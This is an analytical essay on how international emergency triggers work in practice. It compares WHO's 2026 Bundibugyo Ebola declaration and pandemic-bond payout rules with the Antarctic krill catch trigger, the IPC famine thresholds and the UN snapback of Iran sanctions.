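On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the north-eastern Congolese province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). Ten days later a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that caused earlier large Ebola epidemics. Uganda confirmed two imported cases on 15 and 16 May.

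Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, without waiting for a committee. (PAHO (2026) dates the decision to 16 May.) He had ten laboratory-confirmed cases, eight in Congo and two in Uganda, whereas Chan had more than a thousand in August 2014. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out his reasons:

- Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested an outbreak much larger than the count.
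- Clusters of deaths had appeared in several areas, and nobody could trace how many of the cases were connected.
- Fighting, a humanitarian crisis and constant movement of people raised the risk of further spread.
- No regulator had approved a vaccine or treatment for this virus.

Half of the COVID-19 committee had favored waiting because of uncertainty, but Tedros now treated it as a reason to act. Acting on early data did little harm. The statement at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but the WHO corrected the text the same day after a second test came back negative.

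Anderson (2026) notes in *WHO*, a report for Health Policy Watch, that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. Article 12 already allowed this order, so part of the delay in earlier emergencies came from the habit of convening the committee first.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision. WHO published formal recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision". That suggests a weakness in the new sequence, because experts who meet two days after a worldwide announcement will find it awkward to disagree, and the Regulations give no one else a say. The risk is theoretical so far, since the loudest criticism, from US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, was that WHO had been "a little late".

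Tedros also found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, a higher alert that had existed for only eight months. In his statement he gave detailed reasons for the lower alert but none for this finding. He probably judged that the outbreak did not meet the criterion of wide spread, since Ebola passes through body fluids and the WHO rated the risk as very high in Congo, high in the region and low elsewhere. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), he reached the same conclusion after the committee's August meeting, when Congo had thousands of cases. The choice had few practical consequences because the higher alert adds no binding duties.

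### Have committees applied the criteria consistently?

Hemmat and colleagues read 101 committee statements and found that committees used the criteria unevenly. An earlier paper, *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (Mullen, Potter, Gostin and colleagues, 2020), reviewed the published statements on the nine events that committees had considered by then, six of which became emergencies. It also found that committees explained their decisions inconsistently and relied on considerations outside the definition. Both studies depend on what committees chose to publish, so some of the inconsistency may come from how the statements were written rather than how the decisions were made.

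Comparing two Ebola decisions avoids that problem. In June 2019 the Kivu outbreak had passed 2,000 cases when infected travellers carried it into Uganda. The committee met for the third time and advised against a declaration. In May 2026 two infected travellers from Congo reached Uganda, and within a day Tedros cited them as proof of international spread. The geography and route were nearly the same, though the 2019 outbreak was far larger.

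The best defence of the difference is that responders in 2019 already had an operation under way and a vaccine that was still experimental but apparently very effective. Those facts are more relevant to how badly the world needed an alarm than to whether the event was extraordinary and a risk to other states, as the definition requires.

### Have states followed the travel advice?

A large minority of states did not follow the WHO's travel recommendations during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2017) looked for public information on the entry rules of every state bound by the International Health Regulations and found it for 187. Of these, 58 went beyond the recommendations, and 43 of the 58 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. The method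 would miss any restriction that a government did not publish.

In its statement of 17 May 2026, the WHO said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, and that such measures had no scientific basis. The first ban, a US order, took effect the next day. It barred certain non-citizens who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, although South Sudan had reported no cases. Four days later the CDC extended it to permanent residents. By 25 May, Bahrain, Jordan and Rwanda had also announced entry bans, according to AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026), and Uganda had suspended flights to and from Congo. Canada followed by the end of the month.

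The formal recommendations of 22 May were milder than the first statement, noting that the WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time". Tedros continued to argue against restrictions. In Congo on 30 May he warned that they could discourage countries from reporting cases openly (Tasamba, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026), and in Kampala in June he called the measures against Uganda unnecessary (allAfrica, *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*, 2026). After a woman who had travelled from Uganda tested positive in Nigeria in October, Uganda itself barred anyone who had been in Congo from passing through (allAfrica, *Ebola*, 2026).

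Governments ignore this advice because a country that refuses a few hundred travellers loses almost nothing and its ministers look decisive, while the country that reported the outbreak bears the cost of the ban. The evidence is also more mixed than the WHO's first statement implied. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus outbreak* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used a mathematical model to estimate that closing off Wuhan cut the number of cases exported abroad by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February 2020. It also found that restrictions do little in the long run unless countries reduce transmission at home. A ban can therefore delay a virus's spread by a few weeks, which is useful against a new respiratory virus but much less so against Ebola, where officials can find and monitor a traveller's contacts.

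The WHO's stronger argument is that if declarations reliably lead to bans, governments have a reason to hide cases in the next outbreak and to resist a declaration, as West African governments were expected to do in 2014.

### Have declarations brought money and products?

Money tends to follow a declaration, but slowly. For the West African epidemic, Grépin (2015), in *International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak*, counted $2.89 billion in pledges by the end of 2014, of which about $1.09 billion had reached the affected countries. In June 2019 the WHO had received $44 million of the $98 million it needed for six months of work in Kivu. A week after the July declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million. That funding cannot all be attributed to the declaration, because a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people, had frightened donors in the week of the declaration.

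The figures for 2026 look much like those for 2014:

- On 5 June the WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, announced a six-month plan costing $518 million. The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, quotes Tedros as saying that responders were "still playing catch-up".
- Two weeks later donors had paid less than 10 per cent of what they had pledged, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Death Toll in DRC and Uganda Passes 200* (2026).
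- In mid-July the WHO had less than half the money it needed, as CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reported.
- By September the cost of a six-month plan had reached $1.3 billion, according to The Standard's *US pledges $267m as DRC outbreak dominates UNGA health talks*.
- Pledges, including help in kind, came to about $2.9 billion in September. When Congo passed 10,000 confirmed cases, two-thirds of that was still outstanding, according to Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*.

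Emergency declarations seem to be effective at getting donors to pledge money. No study has been able to compare these pledges with what donors would have given without a declaration, and there is no obvious way to do so, because the outbreaks declared emergencies are also the ones that frighten donors most.

The evidence on vaccines and tests is mixed. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, announced its first three COVID-19 projects on 23 January 2020, a week before the declaration. Scientists needed the virus's genetic sequence, which Chinese researchers had published on 11 January, and did not have to wait for the WHO. By contrast, the European Union announced a vaccine donation on the day of the second mpox declaration, and Congo received its first doses three weeks later, having received none during the first mpox emergency.

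The 2026 declaration on Bundibugyo Ebola triggered several prepared procedures. WHO convened its vaccine advisers on 19 and 25 May (WHO, 2026), and more than 1,300 people joined a research meeting on 22 May (ANRS MIE, *Emergency Scientific Consultation on the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Outbreak*, 2026). The declaration also started the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of an emergency (IPPS, the mission's secretariat, *Day Zero*, 2026).

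The 100 days ended on 25 August. The WHO's research lead, Vasee Moorthy, had said in May that no doses of the most promising vaccine existed for a trial and that making them would take six to nine months. Infokava, a minor news site that relays WHO figures, reported in *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) that vaccination of patients' contacts, and of those people's own contacts, began with an experimental vaccine on 30 November, 197 days after the declaration. A declaration can get scientists and regulators working together within days, but vaccination is delayed if nobody has paid to stockpile doses beforehand.

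### Did the alarm fail, or the response?

The most influential account of what went wrong with COVID-19 is *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The WHO set up the Panel at its members' request, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led it. The Panel concluded that Tedros could have declared an emergency when the committee first met on 22 January 2020, and that the Regulations had held the WHO back. It also called February a lost month, in which most governments waited to see what would happen.

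The Panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also wanted Directors-General to declare emergencies as a precaution and to tell each country, on the same day, what to do.

A second review, led by the German epidemiologist Lothar Wieler, reported in the same month on how the Regulations had functioned during COVID-19. It judged most of the text sound and put more emphasis on governments' failure to follow it. In its view, many governments had applied the Regulations only in part, did not know them well enough or had deliberately ignored them. If so, a faster alarm would still have reached unprepared governments.

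The Panel's own evidence gives this some support. If most governments did little in the four weeks after 30 January, they would probably have done little with the extra eight days that an alarm on 22 January would have given them. The Panel's best answer is that governments waited partly because a declaration did not require anything definite of them, so the weak response was a fault in the alarm's design. That is persuasive up to a point, but on 30 January WHO did advise countries to prepare to find, isolate and trace cases, and most did not do so on any scale.

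The May 2026 declaration came close to what the Panel had wanted. Tedros made it as a precaution two days after laboratory confirmation, and his statement listed actions for the affected countries, their neighbours and all other countries. Congo's outbreak still became the largest in the country's history. Uganda, which received the same warning on the same day, confirmed only 20 cases and two deaths, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no new cases there after 16 July.

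| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths among them | New cases a week since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 381 | 62 | – |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 462 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 524 |
| 16 November | 11,504 | 5,630 | 468 |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 | 464 |

The August figures are from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and those for September and mid-November are from The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). The weekly average has barely changed since the summer, so the response has apparently stopped the epidemic from accelerating but has not reduced it. Limited testing could also explain the flat average.

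Much of the damage came before the WHO could have declared an emergency. The WHO's Anaïs Legand thought in May that the outbreak had probably started a couple of months earlier. Routine tests in the region were designed for the more common Zaire species and missed Bundibugyo virus. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa through a province at war, and the first symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. Tedros answered Rubio's complaint by pointing out that the WHO supports national surveillance and does not replace it. He said it was too early to know whether American funding cuts were to blame for the late detection. The WHO controlled the 12-day delay in the table, but the much longer delay came before the first alert.

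The response then ran into obstacles that a declaration does not remove. After six months, the number of laboratories had grown from two to more than two dozen, and there were close to 2,000 treatment beds, according to a joint statement carried in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Most of the early centres of the outbreak were under control. But the virus had reached 67 health zones in eight provinces, two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres, and late pay was causing tension among health workers. Jean Kaseya, who heads Africa CDC, said on 15 November that more than 80 per cent of new cases were people nobody had listed as contacts. He called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure".

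Quick declarations may still be useful. The Kivu outbreak killed about 2,300 people although its declaration took 350 days, but responders there had a vaccine from the first weeks, and nobody can say how much faster this outbreak would have grown with a later declaration. The comparison with Uganda is also imperfect, since Uganda faced a few imported cases in peacetime. But cutting the WHO's own delay from months to days did not prevent a very large epidemic in the hardest setting.

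The WHO continued the emergency on 18 November, after a third committee meeting, according to its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*. The following week it evacuated its team from the Mongbwalu area, where the first alert had come from, because of fighting near a hospital. A new plan to May 2027 needs $1.576 billion, about three times the June figure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). By 30 November more than 6,000 people had died and violence was slowing the response, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026). On 29 November a crowd attacked a health centre in Beni shortly after Ebola workers visited it.

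## Do triggers fixed by numbers work better than declarations?

WHO committees have argued for years about what "extraordinary" means. Drafters who set a number instead have that argument beforehand, in calmer conditions, and let whoever does the counting determine whether the threshold has been met. No finding was ever made under the IEA's 7 per cent threshold for group shortages, so it is poor evidence of how well numerical triggers work. Thresholds have been crossed in three other schemes, which cover epidemics, Antarctic krill and famine.

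### The pandemic bonds

In July 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds that paid high interest. If a severe epidemic broke out, buyers would lose some or all of their money, which would go to the world's poorest countries. Similar contracts with insurers raised the cover to $425 million. Donors paid the premiums, which MyJoyOnline put at about $36 million a year. At the launch, the World Bank (2017) listed the viruses covered, among them new influenza strains, coronaviruses and the family that includes Ebola.

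The Bank chose the thresholds with the WHO, using records of past outbreaks. AIR Worldwide, a Boston firm that models disasters, made the finding from the WHO's published counts, so no official had to declare anything. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus, which COVID-19 met at very different times:

| Condition | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|
| At least 250 cases | About 20 January 2020 |
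| At least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank | About 1 February, in China alone |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | End of February |
| At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | 24 March |
| Exponential growth of cases in countries that borrow from the Bank | Week beginning 31 March |

Laboratories also had to have confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases, which caused no delay.

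AIR tested growth over two weeks at a time. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* reported that growth fell short in the first usable window, which ended on 6 April. The next window, from 31 March to 13 April, passed. China, a Bank borrower, had most of the group's early cases but few new ones by March, which may explain the first result. The growth test therefore seems to have delayed the payout by about a week. The 12-week wait delayed it longer, since the counts of cases and deaths had passed their thresholds by the end of February.

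Even the waiting period required judgement. The Bank dated the start of the outbreak to 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of it. If the Bank had chosen 8 December, when the earliest patient known at the time fell ill, the 12 weeks would have ended on 1 March.

AIR reported on 17 April that COVID-19 had met every condition, 78 days after the WHO declared an emergency. Ten days later the scheme's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The last of the money arrived by 30 September. The total was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus, made up of all $150 million of the riskier class of cover and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer class. Bondholders lost $132.5 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and insurers paid the rest.

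### Why Ebola brought no insurance payout

The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 was the kind of disaster the scheme was meant for, since its founders created it after the West African epidemic of 2014. Yet bondholders lost nothing. When the death toll stood at 2,169, GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reported that this was because the outbreak had not killed enough people in any other country. The Ebola terms, like those for coronaviruses, required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda, the only other country the virus reached, had four.

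If 20 people had died in Uganda, investors would have owed money even if the epidemic in Congo had been no worse. The drafters presumably treated spread across a border as a sign that local responders could not contain an outbreak. It is a poor sign in a country as large as Congo, where a virus can travel hundreds of kilometres without crossing a border.

The same facility also had a cash window that donors controlled. It could open after as few as 30 Ebola deaths in one country, according to MyJoyOnline, and the steering body then decided whether to pay. The window provided $50 million for the eastern Congo epidemic in 2019, after $11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in 2018. The facility therefore paid for the eastern Congo epidemic under its discretionary trigger but not under its numerical one.

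The World Bank defends the insurance as protection against a worst case, with the cash window for smaller emergencies. It also argues that COVID-19 triggered the payout early for the countries concerned, which had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total. That percentage implies a world total of about 750,000, the figure at the end of March, but the WHO had counted more than 2 million cases by the time AIR reported. The poorest countries' counts were also low partly because they had few tests.

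The Bank's other defence is that the poorest countries received almost twice the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums. *The future of pandemic financing*, by Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, which advises on disaster finance, also notes that the payout exceeded all the public money put into the facility. But a policy that pays out during the worst pandemic in a century was always likely to look like a good buy afterwards. The more relevant comparison is with paying the same premiums into the cash window, which could have sent that money to outbreaks as they occurred, including the one in Congo.

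Critics objected mainly that the terms were too hard to meet and that investors earned too much for the risk. These complaints are hard to address together, because investors charge more for a bond that pays out more readily. For a given premium, donors can have an early trigger or a large sum, but not both. They chose a large sum, although the facility was meant to provide money quickly. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

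### The krill trigger

Krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat in large quantities. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 states and the European Union, sets the fishing rules by consensus. In 1991 it limited the krill catch in the South Atlantic sector to 1.5 million tonnes a season. Members worried that fleets might take the whole catch from a few feeding grounds, so they agreed to set separate limits for smaller areas if the catch passed 620,000 tonnes.

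The 620,000 figure has no biological basis. CCAMLR explains in its 2025 fishery report that the figure is the sum of the largest catches ever taken from each part of the sector, regardless of year. It did not change when a survey and better models later supported a much higher overall limit.

In 2007 the members turned the threshold into a ceiling. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) sets an overall limit of 5.61 million tonnes of krill, but fleets may take only 620,000 tonnes, or 11 per cent of that, until the commission has divided the total among smaller areas. The 1991 version would have obliged governments to negotiate once the fleet had passed the threshold, whereas under the 2007 version the fleet has to stop there and governments that want more krill have to negotiate first.

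A further rule from 2009 spread the 620,000 tonnes across four areas. It allowed at most 25 per cent (155,000 tonnes) from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, up to 45 per cent from each of two other areas and 15 per cent from the last. The rule restrained the fleet. From 2013 to 2021 the Peninsula catch stayed between 146,000 and 162,000 tonnes every season, although the total catch more than doubled between 2013 and 2020.

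But the spreading rule, unlike the ceiling, had an expiry date. Members renewed it a year at a time until October 2024, when they failed to agree and it lapsed. In *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*, Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024) blame both countries and say China wanted the 620,000-tonne limit lifted. At the next year's meeting, Australia and the United States said a single member, which they did not name, had blocked renewal.

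The effect was immediate:

| Season | Peninsula catch (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) | Peninsula share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 157,081 | 450,781 | 35% |
| 2023/24 | 164,641 | 498,350 | 33% |
| 2024/25 | 359,266 | 624,918 | 57% |

In the 2024/25 season the fleet reached the trigger for the first time. CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months before the season was due to end, as PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure* reported. Vessels report their catches every five days and have two more days to file. The catch exceeded the trigger by some 4,900 tonnes, which was only about a day and a half's fishing at July's rate of about 3,300 tonnes a day.

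The catch limit worked as written but did not prevent the concentrated fishing that had led members to adopt it. Ships race until the total runs out, so each owner gains by fishing early where krill are densest. Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026) observes that a fleet can obey any total while fishing hardest in the most sought-after places. This is a mild form of gaming, because nobody broke a rule or misreported a catch.

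Members disagree about whether it did any harm. In its report on the October 2025 meeting, CCAMLR records its scientific committee's advice that the 620,000-tonne trigger alone is not precautionary and that members urgently need to spread the catch. China replied that fleets naturally gather where the krill are, that the Peninsula had suffered no ecological damage and that every vessel had complied. Russia wanted scientific criteria for measuring the impact first. This objection has some merit, since sea ice may also have shifted the fleet, and members have not defined "concentration" or measured its effect on predators. But the 2009 rule was a precaution, meant to avoid waiting for that evidence.

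Voluntary restraint did not replace the lapsed shares. Some members pointed out that an association of krill companies had promised to keep to them, but that the fleet had not done so. Chile said its own industry had left the Peninsula when the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes.

At that meeting, members could not agree to bring back the spreading rule. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reported that they also rejected a Norwegian plan to raise the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes. The fleet reached the trigger again on 12 August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Antarctic krill fishing* (2026). When the commission met two months later, it again adopted no new krill rules. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports that Norway's bid for a larger catch also failed again.

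Both outcomes follow from the need for consensus. Any member can block a higher ceiling, so the current one survives. The spreading rule expired because it needed renewal, which any member could also block. What would happen without an agreement therefore mattered more than the number.

### The famine thresholds

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid groups and governments, sorts areas into five phases of hunger. An area is in famine, the fifth, when it meets three conditions together:

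- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day. This makes a false alarm unlikely, but a famine finding comes after many people have died. UN officials often say that about half of the roughly 260,000 deaths in Somalia's famine occurred before the declaration of July 2011. To make up for this, the IPC publishes projections and risk-of-famine warnings that donors can act on, but the word "famine" attracts far more attention.

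Analysts can seldom measure all three conditions during a war. The IPC's rules therefore allow them to find famine on "reasonable evidence", when two thresholds have clearly been passed and they judge that the third probably has been too. A standing committee of independent experts reviews such cases. This exception has become important because recent famines have been in war zones.

The committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region, in August 2024. By December the IPC had added two more camps and parts of the Nuba Mountains, and in November 2025 it added the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli. Later surveys found child malnutrition above the famine threshold in two more districts of North Darfur, Um Baru and Kernoi. In early 2026 the IPC issued an alert but did not classify famine there, because it lacked enough evidence on deaths and food.

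In August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Across the Gaza Strip, more than half a million people faced catastrophic hunger. The committee thought conditions in neighbouring North Gaza were probably as bad or worse, but it had too little data to classify the area. A numerical trigger can therefore miss the worst-hit place because the fighting there keeps surveyors out.

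Israel rejected the Gaza finding, partly by arguing that the IPC had lowered the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent. The IPC's rules already included the 15 per cent threshold, which applies to a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm. This is quicker to measure than weight and height and usually identifies fewer malnourished children. But a reader who knew only the better-known 30 per cent threshold could easily conclude that the IPC had lowered it.

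The dispute over deaths was harder to settle. In a population of about a million, the threshold is about 200 deaths a day, while Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole war. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the threshold also covers deaths from disease made worse by hunger, and the committee argued that the ministry's records missed most deaths outside hospitals. That is plausible, since few hospitals were still working, but it is an expert inference, and critics were right that nobody had counted the deaths.

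Warring parties can influence the data more directly. Sudan's government announced in December 2024 that it was leaving the IPC, a day before the report that found famine in new areas. The experts published anyway, because their procedure does not require the government's consent. A government or militia that controls the roads can still prevent a finding by keeping surveyors out, and the IPC's rules set no penalty for doing so.

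A famine finding triggers no automatic response. No treaty obliges donors to pay, armies to open roads or the UN Security Council to meet. The nearest thing to a duty is Council Resolution 2417 of 2018, which asks the Secretary-General to report promptly when conflict threatens to cause famine. The Council promised only to give such reports its full attention.

The practical effects of famine findings have varied. Donors responded quickly in Somalia in 2011, but they funded less than half of the UN's 2025 appeal for Sudan, a year after the first finding there. The finding in Gaza added to the pressure on Israel, though there is no good way to separate its influence from the other pressures that led to the ceasefire. In December 2025, two months after the ceasefire let in more food, the IPC no longer found famine anywhere in Gaza.

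### What numbers can and cannot settle

In the two epidemics covered by both the World Bank's insurance and the WHO's declarations, judgement was better for recognising the emergency and the numerical trigger was better for making people pay. The WHO's declaration came first both times. It took 350 days in eastern Congo, but the insurance never paid out for that epidemic. However, the declarations released no fixed sum, whereas the insurance's bondholders gave up $132.5 million without anyone having to persuade them.

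Much of the difference between the three schemes comes from how directly each number measures the harm. Tonnes of krill are easy to count, but the harm depends on where the ships catch them. Deaths in a second country are a rough guide to how dangerous an outbreak is. The famine thresholds measure the harm itself, so they are the most meaningful of the three but also the slowest and hardest to verify.

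How often a situation recurs also matters. Economists who study law have long argued that precise rules are worth drafting when the same situation recurs often, and that judgement is better for rare and varied ones. The krill fishery opens every December with the same ships and the same reports, so members can see within a year what a rule does. The World Bank had few modern epidemics on which to base its thresholds, and it tested the coronavirus terms only once.

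Numerical triggers are also unlikely to remove discretion entirely. Someone had to date the start of the pandemic and decide which measurement of malnutrition to accept. These decisions are narrower than deciding whether an event is "extraordinary", and so easier to check, but they can change the result just as much.

A sensible compromise is to use a low number to force a decision and a high one to force action. The World Bank's facility had roughly this structure, with a cash window that could open at 30 deaths and insurance that paid without a vote once its conditions were met. Its weakness was that an epidemic that had killed more than 2,000 people in one country fell between the two, so funding still depended on the votes of three donors, Australia, Germany and Japan, and on the cash they had contributed.

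## Who should be able to activate or block a trigger?

In the krill fishery, one government's objection ended the catch shares, and one objection was enough to keep the overall limit in place. A decision rule determines which side has to gather votes and what happens if that side falls short. Suppose ten governments must decide on an emergency measure, and four favour it, three oppose it and three take no position. If activating the measure takes six votes, nothing happens. If stopping it takes six votes, it goes ahead. If any one government can activate it, it goes ahead even if the other nine are opposed. The three undecided governments matter most because the rule determines which side their abstention helps.

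### How sanctions on Iran returned

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the deal that July in Resolution 2231 and provided for lifting the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments wanted a way to restore them if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution. The negotiators' answer was the "snapback". Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, set out how it works:

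1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes there has been "significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

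The Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto ends it. A permanent member could complain and then veto the only resolution that could stop the sanctions from returning. Germany could also complain but has no veto, so to bring the sanctions back it would have needed either a permanent member to veto the resolution or seven Council members to decline to vote for it.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued that it still had the right to complain because the resolution named it as a participant. Nearly every other Council member disagreed. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, declined to act while the Council was divided over whether the process had begun, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

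Britain, France and Germany gave their own notification on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of it, enriched up to 60 per cent, had been unaccounted for since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. The three governments had offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they said Iran had not accepted.

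The three governments also faced a deadline. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the snapback would have expired with it. A notification after 18 September would have left less than the full 30 days, so they had to use the power soon or lose it. An expiry date can therefore encourage governments to activate a trigger even when they would prefer to hold it in reserve and keep negotiating.

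On 19 September the Council voted on the president's draft to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine members opposed it and two abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

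Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they required, so they would have failed even without the reversed veto. The nine members who opposed relief would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia or China would have vetoed it. The snapback therefore let a majority prevail over two permanent members, though it would also have let one permanent member prevail over the other fourteen.

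### The legal objections

Russia, China and Iran argue that the sanctions never returned. In their joint letters to the UN, they mostly dispute who may complain and by what procedure, and they do not contest the figures for Iran's uranium.

Their strongest argument is that the three European governments skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. According to *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026), a complaint goes to a joint commission for 15 days, to foreign ministers for 15 more, to an advisory board for another 15 and back to the commission for five. The complaining state may notify the Council only after these steps, which can take up to 50 days. The Europeans say they began this process on 14 January 2020, but the parties soon extended the commission's deadline indefinitely, and Sedehi finds that the commission never met on the complaint. He also points out that the Europeans had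 earlier rejected Iran's reasons for scaling back its commitments because Iran had not completed the same procedure.

Paragraph 11 of the resolution, however, requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. A lawyer reading the resolution together with its annex could defensibly conclude that the longer procedure limits that paragraph or that it does not, and the resolution names nobody to decide between the two readings.

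The argument that the Europeans lost their right to complain is weaker. Russia and China say the three governments broke the deal first by going along with American sanctions after 2018, but France denies any breach. The International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept the clean hands doctrine, the idea that a party in breach cannot enforce an agreement. Still, the claim resembles the one that defeated the United States in 2020, which suggests the drafters should have stated whether a state that leaves or breaks the deal keeps its right to complain.

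Russia, China and Iran also say that Resolution 2231 and everything in it ended on 18 October 2025. This adds little to their case. Under paragraph 12, a successful snapback terminates the expiry clause in paragraph 8, so a valid notification would have ended that clause three weeks before 18 October, and without a valid notification the sanctions had never returned.

In practice, the UN's own staff made the most important decision. In 2025 the Secretariat notified member states that the old resolutions applied again and restored the sanctions committee's web page. Iran objected to the notice, and Russia asked for the announcement to be removed, arguing that UN staff may not take sides between governments. The drafters had designed the procedure to work without anyone's approval, but it still depended on an official deciding whether it had taken effect, and that official reached opposite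 conclusions in 2020 and 2025.

### How far states have applied the sanctions

The returned measures include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology, asset freezes and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. They bind every UN member, but governments have to put them into national law. The G7 foreign ministers and the EU welcomed the return, and the EU restored its matching measures within two days. In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss implementation, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). Russia and China don't consider themselves bound by the measures, and Sedehi expects many other states to use the dispute as a reason not to enforce them.

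No neutral body is recording breaches of the UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so any member can block a new listing or an inquiry into a breach by objecting within ten days. The committee had no chair for most of 2026 because members could not agree on one. In March, Pakistan's delegate told the Council that the dispute was also delaying the appointment of other committees' chairs, according to UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China rejected all eight experts the Secretariat proposed for a monitoring panel in April, and in September they vetoed the panel's renewal, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) describes the committee as unable to do any work.

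Without a panel, the evidence of breaches comes mainly from governments with a stake in the dispute. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said in October that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and African countries, and that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025 (quoted in The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). No independent body has tested these claims, though they may well be true. Compliance was also poor before the dispute. *Snapback*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, calls it spotty "even at the best of times", particularly by Russia and China.

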